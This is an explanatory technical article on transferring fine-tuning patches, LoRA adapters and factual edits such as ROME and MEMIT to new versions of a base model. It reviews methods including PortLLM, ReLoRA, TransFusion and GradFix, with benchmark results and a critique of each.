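# Transferring Model Edits and Fine-Tuning Patches to New Versions of a Base Model

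## What is being carried over, and what changes when the base model is upgraded?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers pretrain the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model, then change it to correct an outdated fact, fit one customer's documents, or decline certain requests. A patch is any stored change of this kind made to a base model after its release.

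Developers replace base models often, and a patch made for one version may work badly or not at all on the next. The old base is the model the patch was originally made for, and the new base is the release that replaces it. The old patched model is the old base with its patch applied. The scope of a patch is the set of inputs on which its maker wants the output to change. Carrying a patch over means getting the new base to behave as the old patched model did within that scope, while keeping the new base's improvements.

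### What a patch leaves behind

The smallest patch is an edit, a narrow change meant to alter one fact or response and leave the rest alone. Editing methods typically compute a change to a few of the network's weight matrices. The developer then has both the altered weights and the edit request, which consists of the prompt and the answer the model should now give. The request may be one sentence long, and it does not refer to any particular model.

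At the other extreme, in a full fine-tune, the developer continues training on new examples and lets every weight change. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the result as Φ₀ + ΔΦ, the original weights plus a change, and note that the change contains as many numbers as the original. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones recovers ΔΦ, which researchers call a diff vector or task vector. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, ΔΦ takes up about 3.4 gigabytes. The training examples also remain if anyone kept them.

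Hu and colleagues designed the LoRA adapter to avoid storing so much. Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying a vector x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds a second, trainable path beside it:

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is much smaller than d or k, so the adapter holds far fewer numbers than W₀. A square matrix with 2,048 rows holds about 4.2 million numbers, while its adapter at rank 16 holds 65,536. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified base, and it updates only A and B. A developer can later add BA to W₀, so that the model runs no slower than before, and can subtract BA to recover the base.

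Hu and colleagues cut the stored checkpoint for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which studies personal adapters for phones, uses a much smaller base model, Alibaba's open Qwen3-1.7B. Its rank-16 adapter has 17.4 million parameters, about one per cent of the base model's total, and also takes up about 35 megabytes.

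An adapter consists of corrections to specific weights in a particular network, so the 35-megabyte file cannot generate text without its base model.

### Refresh and generation change

A refresh is an upgrade that changes only the weights, such as the step from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5. It keeps the same architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers) and the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such updates as typically the product of continued pretraining. A generation change alters the architecture, the tokenizer or both.

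The configurations that Chen and colleagues collected show how different the two can be:

| Upgrade | Kind | Layers | Standard / linear attention layers | Vocabulary (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Refresh | 36 to 36 | 36 / 0 to 36 / 0 | 151,936 to 151,936 |
| Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Generation change | 28 to 24 | 28 / 0 to 6 / 18 | 151,936 to 248,320 |
| Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini | Generation change | 32 to 32 | 32 / 0 to 32 / 0 | 32,064 to 200,064 |

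In the middle row, the old adapter has a pair of matrices for each adapted projection in each of 28 layers, but the new base has only 24 layers. Dropping the matrices for four layers would not solve this, because the tenth layers of the two networks, for example, don't necessarily perform the same function.

The attention layers are another obstacle. Attention lets the computation at one token use information from earlier tokens. A standard attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value, then compares the query with the keys of earlier tokens. In Qwen3.5-2B, three of every four attention layers are linear-attention layers, which instead keep a fixed-size running summary. These layers lack the same query, key and value matrices, so an adapter trained on those matrices has nothing to attach to there. The feed-forward matrices, which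 process each token's vector separately, keep their shape in this upgrade, but they receive different vectors because the network around them has changed.

The vocabulary grows by 63 per cent and the token numbering changes, so the same token number may stand for different strings in the old and new models. This doesn't directly affect the adapter's matrices, but it does affect any method that compares the two models' outputs token by token.

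Microsoft's Phi models show that a new generation can change only part of the architecture. Layer count and width stay the same while the tokenizer and the arrangement of the attention heads change, so only some of the old adapter's matrices still have a counterpart of the right shape in the new model.

After a refresh, the old adapter loads without errors but may not work well. Training fitted BA to the vectors that the old base's earlier layers produced. The refreshed layers produce different vectors, and the frozen matrix to which BA is added has changed as well. Gu and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for mathematics on Qwen2-7B, which then solved 80.97 per cent of the school-level word problems in the GSM8K benchmark. The same adapter on Qwen2.5-7B solved 40.03 per cent, against 84.91 per cent for an adapter trained afresh on the new base. A programming adapter improved when moved to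 the new base, from 62.80 per cent on the HumanEval coding benchmark to 75.61, slightly above the 75.00 of a fresh one. Loading successfully is therefore weak evidence that an adapter works, and the developer has to test it on the new base.

### Three tests of an edit

Researchers have settled on three tests for measuring edits. Suppose an old base model was trained on text that ends in 2023, and its developer edits it to add the fact that Sweden has joined NATO.

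The edit has to work on the target input, so the model should answer yes when asked whether Sweden is a member of NATO. It also has to hold under paraphrase and implication. The model should give the same answer to "Does Sweden belong to the Atlantic alliance?" and should no longer list Sweden among the Nordic countries outside NATO. Implication is much harder than paraphrase because the edit has to change answers to questions that share few words with the edit request. The last requirement is locality, which means that outputs outside the edit's scope stay the same. For example, the model should still answer that Austria is not a member and that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden.

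The same tests apply to larger patches, though the scope of these patches is harder to define. An adapter that teaches a house style for customer emails has no single target sentence, and people may reasonably disagree about whether a message to a colleague falls within its scope.

Locality requires a patch to leave unrelated behaviors as they were, but after an upgrade this could mean as they were in the old patched model or in the new base without the patch. The new base is the sensible reference for side effects, because a comparison with the old patched model would count every improvement in the new base as a violation. Users, however, compare the new model with the previous one, and they notice cases that the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *FlipGuard* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), following earlier work on image classifiers, calls these cases negative flips.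 A developer may therefore need both comparisons.

Running the tests on the new base before carrying anything over is also useful, because some edits may no longer be needed. A model pretrained on text from 2025 probably answers correctly about Sweden without the edit.

### Teacher, student and KL divergence

Distillation can transfer a patch without reusing its weights. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Here the teacher is the old patched model and the student is the new base model, usually with a new adapter to train.

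The teacher's output can be more than its final answer. For an input x it gives a probability T(y|x) to each possible output y, and the student gives its own probability S(y|x). The usual measure of the gap between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σ T(y|x) · log( T(y|x) / S(y|x) ), summed over all outputs y

The KL divergence between the teacher's and student's distributions is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Suppose the task is to tag a film, and the teacher gives "dark comedy" a probability of 0.6 and "violence" 0.4. A student that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 picks the same tag, so comparing only the tags would show no difference. The divergence is 0.6 · log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 · log(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31 with natural logarithms. Training that lowers it moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's, even when both already pick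 the same tag.

The order of the two models matters because each term is weighted by the teacher's probability. The penalty is largest when the student gives low probability to something to which the teacher gives high probability. Swapping the two models in the same example gives about 0.23.

The formula also assumes that both models assign probabilities to the same set of outputs. This holds after a refresh, because the vocabulary stays the same, so the developer can apply the formula to the next-token probabilities at every position in a text. After a generation change, the developer can't apply the formula directly to tokens, because the vocabularies differ. The developer then has to find a set of outputs that both models share, such as the tags in the film example, or fall back on training the student on text the teacher has written.

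### Four routes after an upgrade

A developer with a new base model and an old patch has four options, and what they saved often determines their choice before they consider quality.

| Route | What the developer does | What must still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the weight change | Adds the old BA or diff vector to the new base | The stored weight change, and matrices of matching shape or a way to map between them |
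| Repeat the edit | Runs the editing method again on the new base | The edit request, and a method that works on the new architecture |
| Retrain from data | Trains a new adapter or fine-tune from the original examples | Labelled data: inputs paired with the right outputs |
| Distil the old patched model | Trains the new base to match the old model's outputs | An old patched model that still runs, and prompts to put to it |

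Reuse takes the least compute, since it can involve no training, but a generation change disrupts it the most. Repeating an edit on the new model avoids the problem of mismatched weight shapes. This suits a developer who has kept a log of a few hundred factual corrections, but it doesn't help with a full fine-tune, which can't be described in a short request.

Retraining works even if the old model no longer exists, but it needs the training data, which a company may have deleted or never been allowed to hold. Chen and colleagues observe that on a phone, the films or articles a user looked at may remain available as app content after the user's tags and choices are gone.

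Distillation needs no labels because the teacher supplies the answers, including wrong ones. It does need the old base model, so a developer who archives every adapter but deletes the base can no longer use this method. Someone who reaches the old model only through another company's service loses the option when that company shuts the model off.

The routes also differ in what they are meant to preserve. Retraining and distillation are meant to achieve behavioural transfer, where the new model gives the same outputs as the patched old model, whatever computation produces them. Mechanistic transfer is the stronger goal of reproducing the internal computation that made the patch work. Reusing the weight change is the most direct way to attempt this, but adding the same numbers to a different network doesn't guarantee the same computation.

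### Apple's adapters

Apple's developer documentation shows the problem in a shipping product. Apple let app makers train LoRA adapters of about 160 megabytes each for the language model built into its phones, tablets and computers. According to its *Foundation Models adapter training* page, each version of the training toolkit contains the model files for a specific range of operating-system versions, so app makers must train an adapter for each toolkit version to support people on different systems. Apple suggests 100 to 1,000 training examples for a basic task and more than 5,000 for a complex one, and it lists retraining for system updates among the reasons to try prompting first.

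App makers don't choose when the base model changes. Apple's change log, *Foundation Models updates*, lists a new on-device model released with version 26.4 of the operating systems in February 2026 and another, announced in June 2026, for version 27. The model changes when a person installs the update, so two people using the same app on the same day may be running different base models. The toolkit page lists no release for 26.4, and neither page covers how well an adapter trained with the 26.0.0 toolkit works on the 26.4 model.

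Apple no longer supports adapters as of version 27, according to a respondent writing for the company in the Apple Developer Forums' *Adapter Training Toolkit* thread, who was answering an app maker's question about whether a successor was coming. The toolkit page now lists 26.0.0 as the last release and as incompatible with the new systems. App makers who ship custom adapters may well still have their labelled data, and the toolkit they downloaded can still run the old patched model, but they have no supported way to attach a new adapter to Apple's new base model. They can move the behaviour into prompts, or train a different model and connect it through the interface for outside models that Apple introduced in the same June update.

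## When can the old weight change be reused on the new model?

The simplest form of reuse adds the old diff vector to the new base number by number, with no training and no data. It works only if fine-tuning the new base would have changed its weights in roughly the same way:

(old patched model − old base) ≈ (fine-tuned new base − new base)

### Adding the diff vector to a new release

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this on two releases of Meta's Llama. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained Llama 3.0 8B from those of its Instruct version, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, and added the difference to the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. They then ran six benchmarks on the resulting model. GSM8K tests school-level mathematics, MATH tests competition mathematics, ARC-C and GPQA test science reasoning,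 MMLU tests general knowledge, and IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. The scores are percentages.

| Benchmark | Old patched model (Llama 3.0 8B Instruct) | New base (Llama 3.1 8B) | New base plus old diff vector | Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1 | 56.6 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| MATH | 28.8 | 19.3 | 29.9 | 50.3 |
| ARC-C | 82.4 | 79.2 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
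| GPQA | 31.5 | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 64.9 | 66.8 | 65.1 | 72.9 |
| IFEval | 76.6 | 36.4 | 83.3 | 80.5 |

Adding the old weight change turned a model that mostly ignored instructions into one that followed them slightly better than Meta's own version. However, the resulting model scored only 29.9 per cent on MATH, compared with 50.3 per cent for Meta's version.

The old patched model's own scores explain most of that gap. On five of the six benchmarks, the new base with the old diff vector scored within 1.5 points of the old patched model, so the patch transferred nearly intact. But Llama 3.0 Instruct was weak at competition mathematics, and its diff vector couldn't make the new base strong at it. Lin and colleagues also added the Llama 3.1 diff vector to the Llama 3.0 base, and the MATH score rose from 17.3 to 44.7. Most of the newer model's advantage in mathematics therefore came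 from Meta's later fine-tuning rather than the later base.

The patch's side effects also transferred. Instruction tuning had lowered Llama 3.0's MMLU score from 66.7 to 64.9, and the same diff vector lowered Llama 3.1's from 66.8 to 65.1.

The two base models are a favourable pair because they score within about two points of each other on every benchmark. The test therefore can't show whether a reused patch preserves a large improvement in the new base.

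Patches made by reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, also transferred between these two base models. Lin and colleagues took Tülu 3, a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 whose last training stage uses reinforcement learning, and added its diff vector to Llama 3.0. The resulting model scored 85.1 on GSM8K and 82.4 on IFEval, compared with 87.9 and 81.5 for Tülu 3.

Their language experiment is closer to what a small developer would do. They fine-tuned Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples each of Malagasy, Sinhala and Turkish, then added each diff vector to Llama 3.1 Instruct. On translated MMLU, Turkish rose from 27.7 to 43.2, matching the old patched model. Malagasy rose from 27.6 to 32.3. Sinhala fell from 33.0 to 32.3, because the unpatched new model already beat the old patched model's 29.0. The Malagasy and Sinhala scores are all fairly close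 to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-option questions, so Turkish is the only convincing success of the three.

### How close do the two bases have to be?

To vary the distance between old and new base, Lin and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints saved during pretraining. They treated five checkpoints as five successive releases. The first three come from the main stage of pretraining on web text, after 300,000, 600,000 and 929,000 steps. The last two come from a shorter second stage on higher-quality and more technical data, after 6,000 and 12,000 further steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 mathematics examples, computed five diff vectors, and added each one to the other four checkpoints. These are the GSM8K scores:

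| | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Checkpoint 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 13.2 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Plus diff vector from 1 | – | 26.6 | 32.0 | 27.5 | 19.6 |
| Plus diff vector from 2 | 19.0 | – | 39.8 | 25.9 | 17.3 |
| Plus diff vector from 3 | 14.3 | 25.0 | – | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| Plus diff vector from 4 | 11.8 | 18.0 | 22.6 | – | 77.1 |
| Plus diff vector from 5 | 11.9 | 16.0 | 24.0 | 72.9 | – |
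| Fine-tuned directly | 45.1 | 50.7 | 60.4 | 75.7 | 75.5 |

Adding the diff vector from its near neighbour raises checkpoint 5's score from 65.5 to 77.1, slightly better than fine-tuning checkpoint 5 directly. Adding the diff vector from checkpoint 1 instead lowers the score to 19.6, so a bad match can destroy ability that the new base already had. All five diff vectors came from the same training data and procedure and differ only in the base each was trained on.

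Lin and colleagues explain the pattern by linear mode connectivity. Two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂ are linearly mode connected if every model on the straight line between them, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂ with α running from 0 to 1, has low loss (the error that training reduces). Many pairs of networks don't have this property. A region of high loss separates them, so their average works badly even though each network works well. When the whole line has low loss, researchers say the two models lie in the same basin.

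This matters for patches because a diff vector is a change to the weights that lowered the loss on some task from one starting point. If the new base lies in the same basin, the loss around it probably has a similar shape, and the same change is likely to help there too. If high loss separates the two bases, a change that lowered the loss from one may raise it from the other. The OLMo results broadly fit this explanation. Diff vectors mostly help when transferred among checkpoints 1 to 3 or between 4 and 5, but most transfers between the two groups have no effect or cause damage.

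The support for this is indirect, though, because Lin and colleagues infer the connectivity from which transfers worked and don't report measuring the loss along the lines between checkpoints. Connectivity also can't fully explain the results, since the line between checkpoints 3 and 4 is the same in both directions but the effect of the transfer depends on the direction. Adding the diff vector from checkpoint 3 raises checkpoint 4's score by about four points, but adding the one from checkpoint 4 lowers checkpoint 3's score by about two.

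Lin and colleagues add that stronger base models make better use of a transferred patch. For checkpoints 1 to 3, the best transfer scores 20 to 26 points below direct fine-tuning, while for checkpoint 4 it scores less than three points below. But the strong checkpoints, 4 and 5, are only 6,000 training steps apart, while checkpoints 1, 2 and 3 are spaced about 300,000 steps apart. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a base model's strength from the effect of its closeness to the model the patch came from.

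The number of training steps between two checkpoints doesn't reliably predict how well a patch will transfer. Checkpoints 3 and 4 are also only 6,000 steps apart, but the training data changed between them and transfer was much weaker. A developer deciding whether to try an old patch should consider what the provider changed in training as well as how long it trained. Providers often don't disclose this, so in practice the developer has to add the patch and measure the result.

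A failed transfer may still be a usable starting point for training. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoint 5 from the damaged state that scored 19.6, it reached 78.6, compared with 75.5 when they fine-tuned the untouched checkpoint. Starting from a reused diff vector also made training converge faster, and they repeated the procedure across successive checkpoints. Part of the gain may come from extra training, since the reused diff vector already reflects a full round of fine-tuning on the same examples. A developer who has the old patch has already done that round, but still needs the training data to fine-tune the new model.

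### PortLLM's case for reusing adapters unchanged

A LoRA adapter is also a weight change, so a developer can reuse it in the same way. In *PORTLLM*, Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) claim that old adapters still work on an updated base model without any further training. They simulated an update by continuing to train Mistral-7B on OpenOrca, a collection of instructions and model-written answers. They then took adapters trained on the original model for seven language tasks and added them to the updated one.

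The reused adapters did about as well as new adapters trained on the updated model. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the reused adapter scored 90.24 per cent and the new one 90.67. On WinoGrande, a test of identifying which noun a sentence refers to, the scores were 85.01 and 86.05. On GSM8K the reused adapter scored 41.32 and the new one 34.95, although the new one may have been undertrained because it had only one pass over the training data. Merging an adapter took about half a minute of GPU time, compared with about 40 GPU-hours to train one.

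Khan and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Write θ′ for the updated base, Δ for the old adapter's weight change and Δ′ for the change that fresh training would give. The ideal patched model is then

θ′ + Δ′ = (θ′ + Δ) + (Δ′ − Δ)

The first bracket is the new base with the old adapter, and the second is the error from reusing that adapter. They argue that the error is negligible because both adapters have low rank while the base has high rank. On the four tasks they measured, the error's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is 79 to 194 times smaller than that of the first bracket.

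This doesn't establish that the old adapter works, because it compares the error with the full weights, and any adapter is tiny beside a full weight matrix. By the same standard Δ′ is negligible too, so a developer could leave the patch out altogether. The error counts as negligible even in the proof's worst case, where the old and new adapters point in exactly opposite directions and adding the old one would do the reverse of what the task requires. A useful argument would compare the error with the size of the patch, or with its effect on the outputs.

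The case for PortLLM therefore depends on its experiments, which used mild updates. In the main tests, the update was itself a rank-64 LoRA adapter, so it could change each weight matrix in at most 64 independent directions. Khan and colleagues also tested an update to all the weights, and the adapters still worked, scoring 41.24 on GSM8K and 85.08 on WinoGrande. But this update was again continued training on OpenOrca, not a new release from the model's developer. When Gu and colleagues moved a mathematics adapter between real releases, from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, its score fell by half.

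The adapters also became less effective as the base model was updated further. Khan and colleagues updated Mistral-7B four times in a row on different datasets, adding the original adapters after each update. GSM8K accuracy was 41.32 after the first update and 31.77 after the fourth, and WinoGrande accuracy fell from 85.01 to 80.19. Part of this decline came from the base model, which itself became worse at WinoGrande over the same updates.

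### ReLoRA's repair

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, found that performance degraded sooner. They trained an adapter for MMLU on Llama 3.1 8B, then continued pretraining the base on biomedical papers, Amazon reviews, computer science papers and news articles, in that order. After every stage, the adapter worked less well on the updated model than on the original. Among the updated models, it worked best on the one from the final, news stage, even though that model had been trained the most. They suggest this is because news resembles the original pretraining data. As with OLMo, the kind of training seems to matter more than the amount.

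The updated base still scored higher with the old adapter than without one at every stage. This is a weak comparison, because the base without an adapter scored about 25 per cent on MMLU in their main experiments, no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 per cent for the same model with a different prompting set-up. Much of the adapter's apparent benefit may come from teaching the model to use the answer format the scoring program requires, and this could survive an update even if subtler skills do not.

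ReLoRA repairs the adapter in two steps. It first builds a starting point from two weight changes, the old adapter Δ and the change E that turned the old base into the new one. ReLoRA compresses E to the rank of an adapter and combines the two:

starting adapter = α · E + β · Δ

The method chooses α and β by testing about 20 pairs of values on 512 held-out examples from the task. It uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and picks the next pair where an improvement looks most likely. The best β was between 1.4 and 1.9 for every task and update, so the old adapter worked better when amplified. The best α was between 0.1 and 0.7.

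The second step is ordinary fine-tuning with a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) · (‖A − A₀‖² + ‖B − B₀‖²)

A₀ and B₀ are the starting adapter's two matrices. A large λ keeps the adapter close to its starting point early in training, and the method then cuts λ to a tenth so the adapter can fit the task more freely.

Xu and colleagues report that tuning the two coefficients raised accuracy on 20News, a topic-classification task, from 35.6 per cent at α = β = 1 to 77.2 per cent. Plain reuse corresponds to α = 0 and β = 1, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily measure how well it works. The new base already contains E, so setting α to 1 appears to add most of the update a second time.

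A fairer comparison gives every method some fine-tuning on the new base. On Llama 3.1 8B updated with OpenOrca, average accuracy over six tasks was 88.8 per cent for an adapter trained from scratch, 89.2 for the old adapter with further fine-tuning, and 89.9 for ReLoRA. The total time for all six tasks was 12,628 minutes from scratch, 6,671 for the old adapter, and 5,437 for ReLoRA. Reusing the old adapter accounted for most of the time saved, and ReLoRA's additions cut the remaining time by 18 per cent.

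The headline claim of an 8.9-fold speed-up warrants more caution. The figure compares times to reach 91 per cent accuracy on one task, MNLI. Xu and colleagues give 255,328 seconds (about 4,256 minutes) for training from scratch, but list the complete process for the same task and model as taking 2,791 minutes.

ReLoRA also loses the main advantage of plain reuse, which needs no labelled examples. ReLoRA needs them both to choose the coefficients and to fine-tune. A developer with that data could retrain instead, so ReLoRA's benefit is lower cost for someone maintaining many adapters.

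### Reordering the weights first: TransFusion

Two networks can compute the same thing with their hidden units in a different order. Suppose one hidden unit in the old base responds to dates and the next to place names, and the new base has these two units swapped. A patch that adjusts the dates unit in the old base would then change the place-names unit in the new one. There is no reason to expect the same order in models that begin training from different random weights.

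Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, try to correct for this before adding the patch. Their method, TransFusion, relies on the fact that reordering a layer's units doesn't change the network's output if the next layer undoes the reordering. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers and P is a permutation matrix, which only changes order, then

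W₁ → P·W₁ and W₂ → W₂·Pᵀ

leaves the network's function unchanged. The method searches for the permutations that make the old base's weights resemble the new base's as closely as possible, then applies the same permutations to the diff vector and adds it to the new base.

Attention layers need extra care because they contain several heads, which are separate attention computations running side by side. Earlier methods treated all the heads as one large matrix and could mix units from different heads, which changes what the network computes. TransFusion first pairs whole heads in the old model with heads in the new one. It compares their singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions and don't depend on the order of rows or columns. A standard assignment algorithm finds the pairing with the smallest total difference. The method then reorders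 units only within each pair of heads.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. If the method has reordered the two differently, the sum combines unrelated units, so TransFusion also reorders the values on the connection to match. The procedure needs the two base models and the patch but no data, and a developer can reuse one set of permutations for every patch made on the old base.

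Rinaldi and colleagues tested it mainly on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, using two versions pretrained on different datasets. The table gives each new base's accuracy on four image-classification tasks and the change, in percentage points, from adding the old diff vector, with and without reordering.

| Task | New base | Plain addition | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 49.02 | −7.62 | +4.95 |
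| DTD (textures) | 47.50 | −0.15 | +0.21 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.42 | −5.39 | +1.10 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 45.97 | −22.00 | +3.64 |

Adding the old diff vector directly hurt performance in every case, while reordering it first produced a small gain. Reordering also protected locality. On ImageNet-R, a set of images unrelated to the tasks, adding the EuroSAT diff vector directly lowered the score by 16.15 points, while adding the reordered one lowered it by 0.06.

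These gains are small compared with the patch's effect on the old base. Fine-tuning had brought the old base well above 95 per cent on three of these tasks, so a rise from 49 to 54 per cent on EuroSAT recovers only about a tenth of the benefit. Using ten labelled images per class to learn how strongly to apply the patch in each layer doubled the EuroSAT gain to 10 points. Rinaldi and colleagues also ran the method on CLIP's text encoder, where it added 2.5 to 6.5 points on four sentence-classification tasks, but they didn't test it on a large language model.

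Permutation is meant for cases where a provider retrains the same architecture from scratch. It is probably less relevant when the new model continues training from the old weights, because its units start in the same positions.

### Filtering by gradient sign: GradFix

Even when the units line up, parts of an old patch may be wrong for the new base. *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which keeps only the parts of the patch that move a weight in the direction where a small change would reduce the new model's loss. That direction is −g, where g is the gradient of the loss.

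The method runs a few labelled examples from the task through the new base and computes the gradient for each, without updating any weights. For each weight, it takes a majority vote over the examples on whether the weight should go up or down. It keeps the entries of the old diff vector whose signs match the vote and sets the others to zero. It then scales the result by a factor α and adds it to the new base.

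Suppose a model has three weights, the old diff vector τ is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1), and the gradient of the loss at the new base is (−1, −2, 0.5). To a first approximation, adding τ changes the loss by the sum of the entrywise products, −0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05 = +0.15, so the patch makes the new model worse. Reducing the loss requires raising the first two weights and lowering the third. Only the first entry of τ has the right sign, so GradFix adds (0.3, 0, 0), which changes the loss by about −0.3.

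Every entry the filter keeps adds zero or a negative amount to this sum, so the filtered patch can't raise the loss to first order. This guarantee holds only for a small enough α, because the gradient describes the loss only near the new base's current weights. A useful patch may need a larger step, so the developer has to choose α on a validation set. The guarantee also covers only the task loss, so outputs outside the patch's scope may change.

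A handful of examples can give the wrong sign for some weights. If each example has probability p of giving the right sign, and the examples are independent, the chance that a vote over N examples is right is at least

1 − exp(−2N(p − ½)²)

With 50 examples, this is about 98 per cent when p is 0.7 but only about 63 per cent when p is 0.6, so the filter is most reliable for weights on which the task's examples mostly agree.

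Rinaldi and colleagues tested GradFix on two sizes of CLIP model and on Google's language model T5. For T5, they moved patches from the pretrained version to the instruction-tuned FLAN-T5. They report that GradFix consistently outperformed both plain addition and fine-tuning on the same few examples. It suits a developer who has lost most of the training data but can still write or find a few dozen labelled cases. Computing gradients requires much more memory than running the model, but only briefly.

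### When the shapes differ

Reordering and sign filtering both require matrices of the same shape. If the new base is wider, the developer needs a way to translate between the two models' internal vectors. Suppose a matrix P converts the vectors entering a layer of the old model into those entering the matching layer of the new one, and Q does the same for the vectors leaving it. If both maps preserve lengths and angles, the old weight change ΔW becomes

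Q · ΔW · Pᵀ

Read from right to left, this product converts the new model's vector to the old model's form, applies the old change, and converts the result back. For a LoRA adapter, the product is (QB)(APᵀ), so the translated adapter has the same rank as the original.

THESEUS transfers a patch between models of different widths without training. It runs the same inputs through both models, finds the rotation that best aligns their internal vectors, and solves directly for a weight change that reproduces the patch's effect on those vectors. It needs sample inputs, and its result depends on how well a rotation can relate the two models.

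LoRASuite also handles changes in the number of layers and attention heads. It calculates a translation matrix from the weights of the two models, then pairs their layers by centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly two layers represent the same inputs. It pairs attention heads by the cosine similarity of their weights. It ends with a short fine-tuning run, so the developer needs some task data.

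These translations need a counterpart for each adapted matrix. The linear-attention layers in Qwen3.5-2B contain no such counterparts, and when Chen and colleagues tried copying an adapter directly from Qwen3-1.7B, the copy failed.

### Preparing an adapter before the upgrade

A developer who expects upgrades can also train the adapter differently from the start. Gu and colleagues compared base models before and after updates and found that continued training mainly altered the task knowledge stored in the feed-forward layers and had less effect on the patterns in the attention layers. An adapter that relies on exact feed-forward outputs is therefore likely to fail after an update, while one that relies on attention patterns has a better chance of working.

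The Trans-PEFT method randomly masks part of the computation inside the feed-forward layers while the adapter is training, and sometimes drops a whole feed-forward layer. Training has to reduce the task loss despite these gaps, which makes the adapter less likely to depend on any particular piece of stored knowledge. After training, the developer removes the masking and uses the adapter normally.

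Gu and colleagues report that adapters trained this way largely keep their performance on an updated base with no further training. The developer does not need access to the future model but must use the method when first training the adapter. The method cannot help an existing adapter unless the original training data is still available.

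## Do factual edits survive further training, and can they be repeated on a new model?

A factual edit is also a weight change, so a developer could try adding it to the new base, as with a diff vector. No published study appears to have tested this directly for the standard editing methods. The available evidence comes from how those methods work and from experiments that train an edited model further.

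### How a locate-and-edit method stores a fact

Locate-and-edit methods find the layers that matter most when a model recalls a fact, then change the weights there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They ran each prompt again with noise added to the subject's name, which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer, and then restored one internal vector at a time from the clean run. The vectors that did most to recover the answer were those just before the answer and those in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name. Feed-forward modules contributed much more there than attention did.

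ROME treats the second weight matrix W of a feed-forward module as a lookup table. The vector k that enters W at the end of the subject's name is the key. The output Wk is the value, which carries information about the subject to later layers. To change the fact, ROME chooses a new value v and alters W so that k produces it. In the simplest case, the edit is

W_new = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying the added matrix by k gives v − Wk, so W_new·k = v. The added matrix doesn't change the output for any vector at right angles to k.

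The method computes k by averaging over 50 short random passages that end with the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find an output v that makes the new answer likely while keeping the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" about the same. The full formula replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both places, where C is the uncentred covariance of the layer's keys. Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. Including it reduces interference with other facts stored in the layer.

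Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended this to thousands of facts at once with a method called MEMIT. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are the corrections they need, the change to one layer is

Δ = R·K₁ᵀ · (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where C₀ = λ · (average of kkᵀ over ordinary text)

A larger λ better protects what the layer already stores. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in the six-billion-parameter GPT-J). After 10,000 MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the requested answer 96.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.0 per cent when ROME made the same edits one by one.

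### Why copying the matrix misfires

Suppose a developer used the simple formula to edit the old base so that it treats Sweden as a NATO member, and now adds the same matrix to a refreshed base. If every key has length one, that matrix is (v − Wk)kᵀ, where k is Sweden's key in the old base. It changes the output for any key q by v − Wk times kᵀq, which is the cosine of the angle between q and k.

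The refreshed layers produce a different key for Sweden. If the new key's cosine similarity with the old one is 0.6, Sweden receives 60 per cent of the correction, which may not be enough to change the answer. If Switzerland's new key has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with Sweden's old key, Switzerland receives 90 per cent, and the model may start describing Switzerland as a NATO member.

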